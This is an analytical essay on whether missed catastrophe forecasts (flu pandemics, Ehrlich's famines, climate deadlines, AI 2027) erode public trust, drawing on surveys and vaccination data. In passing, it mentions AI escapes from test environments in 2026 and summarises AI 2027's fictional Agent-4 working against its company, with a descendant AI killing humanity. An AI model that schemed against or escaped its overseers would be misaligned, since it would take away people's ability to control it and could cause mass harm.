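People hear tornado warnings often enough to learn from them, and the real tornadoes in between restore their trust. Viral AI forecasts have appeared about once a year, and none of the catastrophes they describe has happened. Their audience has seen only forecasts that failed or whose dates have not arrived, so no confirmed forecast has restored its trust. Smaller events could serve as confirmation instead. Some people may have seen the escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026 as a near miss, like a hurricane that hits the next state, and trusted the forecasters more as a result. Others saw a company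 that had been careless with its safeguards.

A tornado warning also usually expires within the hour, and everyone can see whether a tornado came. People must wait years to check a forecast about the end of the decade, and by then many will have forgotten who predicted what. This might protect forecasters from blame for a miss, but it might also harm them, because explaining a miss works best while the audience still remembers the warning.

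Tornado warnings also come from one official agency that most people have no political reason to distrust, whereas AI forecasters have prominent critics, including the president. Many listeners would therefore start well below 80% confidence. Someone who starts at 30% would be down to about 6% after the same three misses. But people who already distrust AI forecasters may not change their minds whatever happens, in which case a miss would not reduce their trust, because they had none.

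When people hear a siren, they look out of the window and check what the neighbours are doing. Sarah DeYoung, who studies disasters at the University of Delaware, told Nautilus that she sees this everywhere in her research. During the Hawaii alert, many people noticed that they could not hear any air raid sirens. People can't check a warning about superintelligence by looking outside, so they depend even more on whether others seem worried. A senator whose colleagues treat a forecast as a joke may take that as evidence against it, regardless of the forecaster's record.

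The biggest difference may be in the response each warning requires. Sheltering from a tornado takes half an hour, and each household decides for itself. A law that slows AI development could cost a great deal, and legislators have to agree on it. In the updating example, two misses reduce the chance that the next warning is right from 41% to 29%. Someone who would act at 1% would still act, as most people probably would if they only had to go down to the basement. But a legislator who fears losing a race with China might want at least a 30% chance of disaster before supporting strict rules. Two misses would change that legislator's vote from yes to no, so even a small fall in trust could lose a bill its most reluctant supporters.

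## Pandemic and climate forecasts that missed, or seemed to

Among the best-known pandemic and climate warnings that people call failures, those about the 2009 flu pandemic have the clearest evidence of lost trust afterwards, though a missed forecast was only part of the cause. Many writers think the 1976 swine flu programme, Paul Ehrlich's famine forecasts and climate deadlines also damaged scientists' credibility, and they may be right, but they offer hardly any data. In longer-term surveys, trust in scientists has fallen mostly among conservatives.

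Pandemic and climate forecasts resemble AI forecasts more closely than tornado sirens do. The predicted events were rare and enormous, most of the forecasters were experts, and politicians had to agree on an expensive response.

| Forecast | What happened | Evidence about trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1976: a new flu might kill as many people as in 1918 | No epidemic, and the vaccine had a rare but serious side effect | Assertion only |
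| 2009: the World Health Organization declares a flu pandemic | The virus spread worldwide but was milder than feared | Trust fell in a Swiss panel, and fewer people at risk in France had flu vaccinations |
| March 2020: about 510,000 Covid deaths in Great Britain if nobody acted | Governments and the public acted | American confidence in scientists fell, mainly among Republicans and for many possible reasons |
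| 1968: hundreds of millions of people will starve | Deaths from famine fell | Assertion only, often from opponents of climate policy |
| 2018: "12 years" to avoid climate catastrophe | 2030 has not arrived | Assertion only |

### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, director of the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole country. President Gerald Ford announced the programme in March, and Congress voted $135 million for it. "The killer never came," Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) write in *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study commissioned by the next health secretary.

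Sencer had called a pandemic a "strong possibility" but had not predicted one, and almost everyone he consulted thought it less likely than not. But he and his superior in the health department refused to give a probability, even to President Ford. This made it hard for Ford to change course, because in July, after months without another outbreak, his advisers could still tell him that a pandemic was possible, just as they had in March.

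According to the epidemiologist Reuel Stallones, the CDC's expert committee considered four possible outcomes, depending on whether a pandemic came and whether the government had a programme. Only a pandemic without a programme would do avoidable harm to public health, so the committee wanted a programme. In the cost-loss model, this amounts to setting K, the damage that a false alarm does to later warnings, at zero.

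In *Reflections*, their book's closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer should have thought harder about the most likely outcome, that no pandemic would come and the CDC would have to explain itself. In their view, the government should have made the vaccine at once but waited for a second outbreak before injecting anyone.

Another health scare saved the programme that summer. Manufacturers would not release the vaccine unless the government took on the risk of lawsuits, and Congress was slow to agree. In early August, men who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia began dying of what looked like flu. Laboratories had ruled out flu by 4 August (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*), but Congress still passed the liability law in about a week. Neustadt and Fineberg thought that without those deaths it might still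 have been pending two years later. The forecast had put the proposal before Congress, but it took an unrelated focusing event to get it passed.

Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after their injections, and nine states briefly stopped vaccinating, although investigators found no link. Even so, about 2.4 million people were vaccinated that week, and 6.4 million were in the second week of November.

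The programme ended in December because Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing illness, seemed more common among vaccinated people. By then more than 40 million Americans had had the injection, twice as many as in any previous flu season. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk to vaccinated people at about one death in two million. That would have been easy to justify during a pandemic, but still no swine flu was circulating.

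Neustadt and Fineberg doubted that the episode had much effect on the general public. They thought it may even have helped, because millions of people heard of flu vaccination for the first time, but they admitted that "nobody has good information" about this. Doctors, journalists and members of Congress, however, remembered a fiasco. A television science reporter told them that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency the press thought above suspicion, and that it had now "lost its innocence". Neustadt and Fineberg expected people to accuse the CDC of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new in preventive medicine. According to the abstract of a later interview with Fineberg, *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), public health credibility also "suffered".

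Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed many officials, so their account of opinion in Washington deserves some weight. But they did not measure trust, and what people called the programme is weak evidence of whether they would ignore the CDC's next warning. By early 1978 the government was proposing a smaller flu programme for older people and others at high risk, which specialists had wanted for years. Officials who remembered the earlier programme as a disaster were apparently still willing to listen to flu experts who wanted a smaller one.

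It is also hard to tell how much of the public reaction was to the false alarm and how much was to the vaccine's side effect. If the vaccine had been harmless, people might have dismissed 1976 as a waste of money and soon forgotten it.

Sencer lost his job in February 1977. Almost thirty years later, he and Donald Millar, who had run the programme, still thought it better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They compared the programme's cost, less than $500 million in 2006 money, with the "astronomical" cost of a pandemic. But they accepted that the decision to start injecting people based on one outbreak was open to serious debate.

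### The 2009 pandemic

In 2009 a pandemic did arrive. A new H1N1 flu virus (swine flu) spread from Mexico and the United States, and the World Health Organization (WHO) raised its alert to the highest level on 11 June. *Monitoring the level of government trust, risk perception and intention*, a Dutch study, gives a total of 18,036 deaths by May 2010. Later estimates that include people who were never tested run to hundreds of thousands, which is similar to the toll of an ordinary flu year and far below that of 1918.

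WHO was therefore right about the spread of the virus, but its warning came to look like a false alarm because most people take "pandemic" to mean something unusually deadly.

Inside Story quotes two Canadian doctors who complained that WHO had dropped severity from its definition of a pandemic just before a virus appeared that met only the new definition. They blamed rigid planning and rejected the theory that drug companies were behind it. Harsher criticism came from the Council of Europe, which challenged WHO's decision to rely on vaccines, as *Vaccine Narratives and Public Health* describes, and from journalists, who reported that some of WHO's advisers had conflicts of interest.

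An independent committee chaired by Fineberg reviewed WHO's conduct and reported in 2011. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the agency's decisions. But it criticised WHO for having no clear way to describe severity and for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret, which had made the suspicions worse.

The best evidence on trust comes from Switzerland, where Bangerter, Krings and colleagues happened to be surveying people about bird flu when the new virus appeared. For *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions* (2012), they questioned the same 602 people in spring 2009 and again a year later. Trust fell in seven of the eight institutions, most in WHO, the pharmaceutical industry and medical organisations.

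Trust fell even for the food industry, which had not issued the warning. In the second survey, half of the respondents rated how much they trusted institutions to deal with swine flu and the other half rated them on bird flu, with about the same results. These findings give some support to the fear that one missed AI forecast will reduce trust in people who had nothing to do with it. But trust might have been falling for unrelated reasons, as there was no comparison group that had lived through a year without a pandemic.

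Many respondents doubted the institutions' honesty as well as their competence. In the second survey, 79% thought the media had exaggerated the risk, and 44% thought the government had played up the crisis to get rid of its stocks of Tamiflu, an antiviral drug. Bangerter and colleagues suspect that trust in WHO and the drug companies fell so much because news about conflicts of interest broke shortly before the second survey. If so, trust in them might have fallen much less after an equally mild pandemic without the scandal.

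Other surveys suggest that much of the scepticism came before anyone could know how mild the pandemic would be. In its early stages, more than two thirds of people in Britain thought the media were exaggerating, and about half thought there was "too much fuss", according to *Who is sceptical about emerging public health threats?* These people were less likely to intend to have the vaccine. *Predictors of influenza vaccine uptake* also lists the belief that there was too much fuss among the reasons for low uptake in Britain. A survey taken only after a forecast has missed will therefore overstate the damage to trust, because it will include people who never believed the forecast.

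### What people in France did afterwards

Surveys of trust don't show whether people changed their behaviour. To find out, Verger, Fressard and colleagues (2018), in *Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France*, used pharmacy records from a permanent sample of about 800,000 people to track vaccination against seasonal flu. Doctors recommend this vaccine every year for older people and those with certain illnesses.

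Before 2009, uptake was rising in every group. Among people aged 65 or over, it rose another 5% in the pandemic season, then fell 12% in the next. In most of the younger at-risk groups, it fell by between 13% and 25%. Part of these drops only reversed the rise during the pandemic. Compared with the season before the pandemic, uptake was down by about 8% among older people (1.05 × 0.88 = 0.92) and 14% among younger people with diabetes (1.06 × 0.81 = 0.86).

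These are moderate effects, close to the 8% drop in what people offered for protection after repeated false alarms in the British seasonal-forecast experiment. But that experiment took ten minutes, while in France uptake stayed low in most groups until at least 2015/16, the last season in the data. Among older people it kept falling by about 2% a season. Verger and colleagues describe a "prolonged confidence crisis", and if they are right, trust can take far longer to recover than the laboratory studies could measure.

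France was an extreme case, however. Its pandemic campaign reached only 8% of the population. *Vaccine hesitancy among general practitioners in Southern France* describes a heated controversy over the campaign's cost, the secrecy of the vaccine contracts, advisers' conflicts of interest and the vaccine's safety. Family doctors, whom many people ask for advice, felt excluded because the government had told people to go to vaccination centres. People who skipped the seasonal vaccine in 2010 may have thought flu was dangerous but distrusted the vaccine. Uptake also fell over similar years in the Netherlands and Spain, where the causes may have been different.

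Making vaccination easier could outweigh the loss. In 2011 the French health insurance system began sending vouchers for free vaccines to more people with coronary heart disease, and uptake in that group rose by 40% in one season, to about a fifth above its level during the pandemic. New recommendations came out at the same time, but there was no such rise among people with neuromuscular diseases, who had been receiving vouchers for years.

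The 1976 programme seems to have had little remaining effect in the United States by 2009. Blank, Bonnelye and colleagues (2012), in *Attitudes of the General Public and General Practitioners in Five Countries*, surveyed 500 people by telephone in each country during the winter of 2009/10. In the United States, 41% of adults said they had received the pandemic vaccine, compared with 11% to 13% in France, Germany, Mexico and China. A lasting cry-wolf effect from 1976 should have put the United States near the bottom, although the countries differed in many other ways and 33 years had passed.

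### Whether 2009 weakened the response to Covid

Bangerter and colleagues worried that the loss of trust would make people less willing to follow advice in the next pandemic. That pandemic came ten years later, but direct measurements of whether they were right are hard to find. A good test would need to follow the same people from 2010 to 2020 and compare those who had lost trust after swine flu with those who had not.

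The evidence is indirect. France, where the 2009 swine flu vaccination campaign had gone badly, was unusually reluctant about Covid vaccines at the end of 2020. But most French adults had been vaccinated within a year, after the government began to require proof of vaccination, recovery or a negative test in restaurants and on long-distance trains. France had also had vaccine controversies before 2009, including one over hepatitis B in the 1990s, so swine flu may have had little to do with its reluctance.

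Swiss people reported little change in their trust in science during Covid. On a scale from 1 (decreased) to 5 (increased), the average was 2.99, according to *Acceptance of Public Health Measures During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Their trust in national health authorities fell slightly, with an average of 2.59. These answers cover only changes during Covid, so they don't measure how much trust people had lost before it.

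Fear of another backlash like the one in 2009 may also have made the people who give warnings more cautious. WHO did not call Covid a pandemic until 11 March 2020, when the virus had reached more than 100 countries. However, it had declared an international emergency on 30 January, so governments that ignored that declaration had already been warned that a dangerous virus was spreading.

### The Imperial College projection

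On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published a model of the Covid epidemic. They projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody took any precautions. They called this scenario unlikely, and most of the report compared measures to reduce deaths. Britain went into lockdown within a week.

The figure of 510,000 deaths was a forecast of what would happen if neither the government nor the public responded to the virus, though critics later quoted it as a failed prediction. That condition was never met, because the government closed schools and shops and many people had begun staying at home before it told them to. By the end of the emergency, Covid had killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom and more than a million in the United States, despite lockdowns and vaccines. Those totals make it hard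 to argue that the projection was absurdly high, though they don't prove the model right, since new variants and treatments changed the disease.

But a conditional forecast can be impossible to test. Nobody could check what would have happened if people had carried on as normal, so a much worse model could have produced a figure of 800,000 and been just as hard to refute. Readers had to judge the forecast by its assumptions, which few of them saw. Some warnings about AI are also conditional. Coxon called AI escaping human control the default trajectory unless people acted, and a headline can easily leave out that condition.

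The projection is often credited with changing British policy, and it probably did speed up the lockdown. But by then television viewers had seen Italian hospitals running out of beds, so officials who doubted the model could look at what was already happening in Lombardy. Legislators have no comparable event against which to check a forecast about superintelligence.

In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists would act in the public interest fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023. Most of the loss was among Republicans. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence rose from 14% to 38%, while Democrats' views changed only slightly.

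The fall in trust shouldn't be attributed to one British model. Most Americans had probably never heard of Ferguson, and in the same years they argued about masks, school closures, vaccine mandates and the origin of the virus. Republicans had also heard their party's leaders criticise government scientists for years. Pew's figures show that trust fell mostly among Republicans, but they can't show how much of the fall was caused by forecasts.

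### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, probably made the most famous failed forecast of the twentieth century. The Washington Examiner's hostile obituary, *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026*, quotes an article of his, reprinted by *The Washington Post* in March 1968, that predicted "vast famines" between 1970 and 1985 in which hundreds of millions of people would starve. His book *The Population Bomb* came out two months later and sold about 3 million copies. According to Stanford Magazine, he appeared on the popular television programme *The Tonight Show* about 20 times.

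Famines since 1968 have killed nowhere near the hundreds of millions of people Ehrlich predicted. Genetic Literacy Project (2026), using figures from the research site Our World in Data, counts 29.7 million deaths in major famines in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s, although the world's population had more than doubled. The comparison slightly exaggerates the improvement, because most of the deaths in the 1960s came from the Chinese famine at the start of the decade, the deadliest on record. That famine also makes Ehrlich's fear easier to understand, since it had killed tens of millions of people only a few years before he wrote.

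Ehrlich said that his warnings were meant to prevent the famines he predicted, which would make his forecast self-defeating. Population Connection, a group that campaigns for a smaller population, adds that he could not have foreseen the jump in harvests from the Green Revolution, when farmers in Asia and Latin America adopted new varieties of wheat and rice. The two defences are hard to reconcile, because if better crops prevented the famines, his warning did not. Plant breeders had begun work on those crops in the 1940s, and farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting the new wheat when his book came out.

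Defant (2026), in *A Skeptic's Guide to Environmental Alarmism*, recalls a 1967 book in which William and Paul Paddock also predicted famine by 1975 and suggested leaving some countries to their fate.

The forecast did influence politics. A Democratic senator, Joseph Tydings, praised Ehrlich's article the day after it appeared in the *Post*, and Ehrlich's book energised the movement for population control. Air & Space Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* blames the book for a wave of repression around the world. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, notes that Ehrlich wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments to help with compulsory sterilisation in India. India carried out a coercive sterilisation campaign in the 1970s, but its government had its own reasons and might have done so without him.

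This is a serious problem for the view that dramatic forecasts are worth the risk. Under the cost-loss argument, a false alarm wastes only some money and perhaps some trust. Here a mistaken forecast helped to justify policies that hurt people who had little power to refuse, and the harm began long before the forecast's deadline passed. Ehrlich's proposal was a bad one, even though he had it ready when attention came, as advocates should under Kingdon's theory.

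His standing held up well. The television programme *60 Minutes* interviewed him in 2023, almost four decades after the famines he predicted were due. Defant notes that he said in 2015 that his language would be "even more apocalyptic" if he wrote the book again. After his death in March 2026, a tribute in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* annoyed Demsas by calling him a visionary. Scientists had other reasons to admire him, including his research on how butterflies and plants evolve together.

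Opponents of climate policy have found Paul Ehrlich's forecasts very useful. The Daily Signal's *Paul Ehrlich’s Failed Doomsday Predictions Expose the Media’s Climate Alarmism Double Standard* treats them as part of the same pattern as today's climate warnings, and Net Zero Watch's *A Short History Of Climate Alarm* opens with a list of old predictions that includes his. The sceptical website Watts Up With That? keeps a running timeline of climate predictions it considers failures. Ehrlich was writing about food and population, not climate models, but these critics can still use him as an example of an environmental scientist who was confident and wrong.

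None of this is evidence that Ehrlich reduced anyone's trust in climate scientists. People who already reject climate policy write these articles, and their readers probably agree with them. To show harm, someone would have to measure whether hearing about Ehrlich lowers trust among readers with no firm view. Demsas is the more worrying example for forecasters, because her complaint does not depend on opposing climate action.

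### Dated predictions of climate catastrophe

Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe to see how forecasters had handled uncertainty. According to their university's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), the review covered 79 forecasts, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates in 48 of them (61%) had passed without a catastrophe. About 43% of the 79 did not mention uncertainty.

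Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while others did so in less than half of theirs. But forecasts that gave a date without expressing any doubt tended to have more search results online. Fame may explain part of this, since one of the repeat forecasters was Prince Charles, now King Charles III, and people would have quoted him however he phrased his forecasts.

Forecasts made before 2000 put the catastrophe an average of 22 years away, and those made since then put it an average of 21 years away. Rode and Fischbeck's university concludes that the apocalypse is always about 20 years off. But only 11 of the forecasts date from before 2000, so at least 37 of the 48 expired ones were less than 21 years old. Many of the newer forecasts must therefore have had much shorter deadlines, while a few distant dates raised the average. A constant average also doesn't prove that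 the same people kept postponing the date, although Prince Charles did replace an expired deadline with a new one.

Rode and Fischbeck argue that repeated failures can undermine trust in the science itself, though they did not measure trust. Fischbeck said that after many failures "I may be unwilling to take future forecasts seriously", and it is reasonable to guess that others would react the same way. But most people in the hazard research did not keep count of false alarms, and few members of the public can have seen more than a handful of these 79 predictions.

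All 48 forecasts whose dates have passed were wrong, but Rode himself points out that they would have been wrong whatever the true risk. The same is true of warnings of extinction from AI.

### Three years, then twelve

Many climate deadlines are dates for acting, not predicted dates of disaster. In June 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy warned in the *Nature* essay "Three years to safeguard our climate" that the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions kept rising or stayed level after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) noted that this deadline had just passed and raised the question of what to do next.

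Nothing visible happens when such a deadline passes, because the consequences come later. The climate warning could have been entirely right about the physics and still have looked alarmist in July 2020. A warning that AI companies must agree on limits by a certain year would have the same problem, since AI systems would probably behave much the same the following January.

The best-known deadline began with an October 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The IPCC concluded that global warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, 12 to 34 years after the report, if it continued at the current rate. Headlines then announced that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe.

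Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) explain in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* that the slogan came from this range. It kept only the earliest year and implied that damage would jump at a temperature threshold, although the damage from warming mostly grows gradually. The slogan had a better basis as a target, because the IPCC also found that emissions would need to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot.

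Asayama and colleagues think deadlines like this one carry several risks. When the predicted disaster doesn't arrive, people may become cynical and stop believing climate science. Politicians may try to extend the deadline, for example by letting temperatures pass the limit and promising to bring them down later, or by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth while emissions continue. The alarm may also appeal mainly to people who are already worried and put off everyone else. Asayama and colleagues wanted the IPCC to challenge the slogan publicly. One of them, the geographer Mike Hulme, has also told Grist that campaigners should stop chasing one deadline after another.

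They give no data on trust, and in 2019 nobody could have had any about a deadline 11 years away. Their argument about politicians extending deadlines is more original. It implies that a missed deadline may do harm even if nobody loses faith in the scientists, because governments will have learned to meet targets only on paper.

However, Asayama and colleagues credit the headlines with sparking the Green New Deal proposal in the United States, school strikes worldwide and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. This may give the headlines too much credit, since Greta Thunberg began her school strike two months before the report came out. The declaration was also symbolic, but in June 2019 Britain made it a legal duty to reach net zero emissions by 2050. Ministers had asked their official advisers to review the target in response to the IPCC's report, so the report, with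 its ranges and caveats, probably did more for that law than the slogan. It also helped that Britain already had a climate law with a target, so Parliament only had to change the number.

The slogan's date is still more than three years away, so it's too early to call it a failure. The IPCC may turn out to have been too cautious in one respect. 2024 was the first year in which the average temperature was more than 1.5°C above its pre-industrial level. The IPCC's threshold refers to an average over many years, so one hot year does not cross it, but the world could well cross it near the early end of the range. The scientists' forecast would then be accurate, but people who remember only the slogan might still decide in 2031 that the scientists had been wrong.

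### Trust in scientists over fifty years

Half a century of expired forecasts does not seem to have worn down general trust in scientists. Since the 1970s the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, has asked people how much confidence they have in the scientific community. Usually about four in ten have had "a great deal". Confidence did not collapse after 1985, when the famines Ehrlich predicted were overdue, or during the 2000s and 2010s, when dozens of dates set by climate forecasts passed.

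The average doesn't show how trends in trust differed by political group. The sociologist Gordon Gauchat analysed these surveys from 1974 to 2010 and found that conservatives began the period with more trust in science than liberals or moderates and ended it with less. Trust among liberals and moderates stayed fairly stable. Failed environmental forecasts might have contributed to the decline among conservatives, but all three groups lived through the same failures. It seems more likely that conservatives were reacting to the political causes scientists had become associated with, including regulation that many conservatives opposed. Those who already distrusted scientists could then cite a failed forecast as a good argument for their view.

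These surveys cover scientists in general. A closer test came in November 2009, when someone published emails hacked from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and critics accused them of manipulating data. Later inquiries cleared the researchers of dishonesty. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues at Yale University compared American surveys before and after the affair and found that trust in scientists as a source of information on global warming had fallen, mainly among people with conservative or strongly individualistic views.

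That affair did not involve a failed forecast. It suggests that determined opponents can damage trust among their own supporters without one, and that a climate movement that had never set a deadline would still have had to deal with the emails. Forecasters who avoid dates can deprive their opponents of one argument, but those opponents would probably still have a receptive audience.

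## When a forecast counts as failed: the case of AI 2027

In 2025 critics were already treating *AI 2027* as a failed forecast, about two years before its main predictions were due. By November 2026 its authors believed that AI research was speeding up sooner than in the scenario. Nobody can yet know who was right about 2027, but forecasters can evidently lose credibility over a prediction long before it can be tested.

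### What the scenario predicted

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. In early 2027 it has agents that outperform the best human programmers. By the middle of the year, these agents have made its research about ten times as fast. A system called Agent-4 then becomes better at AI research than any person, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. Meanwhile, China steals one of OpenBrain's models and tries to catch up.

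The story splits into two endings when OpenBrain finds signs that Agent-4 is working against it. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using Agent-4, and in 2030 an AI descended from it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems it can monitor more easily, and humanity survives.

The AI 2027 scenario places superintelligence in 2027 and human extinction three years later. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) disputes the later date. He thinks a machine civilisation would need far longer to move its materials around the world, and that nobody could prepare a global attack without someone noticing. Someone who accepts all of that could still think the scenario is right about 2027. People might therefore declare the scenario wrong on at least two dates, and the earlier one concerns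 superintelligence rather than extinction.

### What the title meant

AI 2027 says in a footnote that its scenario showed "something like our mode", meaning the most likely single year, and that its authors' median date for AGI was somewhat later. The gap between mode and median is large when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the forecaster gives only a 23% chance of AGI by the end of that year. The median, the point by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, is the end of 2029.

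Eli Lifland told AXRP that the dates in AI 2027 were close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. Scott Alexander, whose own median was later still, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies he saw about an 80% chance that events would go more slowly.

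The title mentions none of this. *Comments on AI 2027*, a post on the LessWrong forum, called the choice "very odd". It argued that because the authors themselves expected later dates, events would seem to refute their warning just before people needed it. A member of the AI 2027 team replied that 2027 was roughly the most likely year for each author who had worked on the timelines forecast. That is a good defence of the story's dates but a weaker one of the title, since few people who hear a year take it to mean the most likely of many. The authors later moved their footnote to the title, and on 22 November 2025 they added a note to the main text saying that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive.

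### A postponement before the deadline

The scenario had a mixed reception in 2025. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, recommended it while noting that nobody can see the future. It also reached senior officials, including the vice president. One critic, a physicist who writes as titotal, argued that one of the models behind its dates would predict superhuman coders within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. If so, the model's output mostly reflected the assumptions built into it.

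The most damaging news for the scenario was its authors' own revision. When Kokotajlo moved his dates back, Marcus announced an official postponement. He also relayed a complaint from Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who worked on AI policy. The Irish Examiner's headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, presented the change as a delay of doomsday, though the article said that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had expected things to take longer. In January 2026 the authors published a correction. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises it as saying that they had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027.

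Critics were entitled to point out that Kokotajlo had revised his forecast. But his median had moved by a year or two, while anyone who took the title literally would have seen a much bigger slip. No deadline had passed, and the critics were objecting to forecasters changing their minds, which people should want them to do when the evidence changes. If each published revision gives opponents something to quote, forecasters have a reason to stop publishing revisions.

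The dates then moved the other way in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published that April and subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The table shows how the forecasts for three milestones changed. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

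| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the update's authors) |

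The rows aren't strictly comparable, because an AI that can replace programmers should be easier to build than one that can replace researchers. This makes the change between the last two rows more striking. Kokotajlo first expected the easier milestone in late 2029, but eight months later, in August, he thought the harder one might well come before 2029.

Nobody seems to have polled people on whether the supposed postponement damaged the authors' credibility, and the loudest complaints came from people who already disagreed with them. Officials were still willing to listen. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. The Coxon thread had probably made an invitation more likely, but senators could have asked someone else if they considered him discredited.

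### The November reversal

On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had studied the company from inside and estimated that it was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario on that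 measure.

They admitted that the acceleration had surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given it less than a 4% chance of happening by November. By its own account, the group that critics had accused of exaggerating had seriously underestimated the acceleration. It also published in a hurry and warned that its modelling might contain mistakes. Its simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, while one version of its main model gave February 2027.

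Other forecasters revised their dates too. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expected superintelligence by 2030 and possibly in 2027. Earlier in the year, he had thought it was at least most of a decade away.

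Not everyone was convinced. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also wondered why those people had needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months. Tadepalli (2026) made the most useful objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR had measured how fast AI was automating AI research. People who doubt that superintelligence is near often accept that AI research will be automated, but they think progress in other fields will then have to wait for real-world data, and the METR report has no evidence on that point.

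Outsiders also can't check the report properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sceptics have to rely on METR's judgment, so its credibility matters more than usual.

The new forecast exposes its authors to more blame than the old one did. In April 2025 Alexander thought the scenario's pace was about an 80th percentile case, so he would have expected a quiet 2027. The November update's authors all now consider a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 more likely than not. If the year passes without one, and without a deliberate slowdown, people will be right to trust their numbers less.

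### AI claims that have come due

Many dated claims about AI have already reached their deadlines. The five in the table include alarming or dramatic forecasts and dismissive ones.

| Who and when | Wording | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marvin Minsky, 1970 | In three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" | 1978 | Missed |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | "Within five years" deep learning would "do better than radiologists" | 2021 | Missed |
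| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | In three to six months, AI would be "writing 90% of the code" | September 2025 | Missed for code in general |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | A 2.3% chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2025 | AI won gold in July 2025 |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | "Pure fantasy", about a forecast of AI's progress in mathematics | No date given | Wrong by autumn 2026 |

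Minsky, a founder of AI research, made his forecast in *Life* magazine, so it may have been one of the first to reach a mass audience. *Life* also quoted him as predicting that the machine would then teach itself until its powers were incalculable. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes the quotation but not his objection. The archive lists only forecasts that failed or are still open, so it does not record successes.

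Hinton's claim shows how wording changes over time. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) files it under "Radiologists obsolete", but he had said that AI would be better than radiologists and that it might take ten years. He also said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, which would have been bad advice even if AI had matched radiologists at reading scans, since that is only part of their job.

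Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not say whose code his prediction covered. That autumn he said it had come true inside Anthropic, but it is listed in the ledger as a miss.

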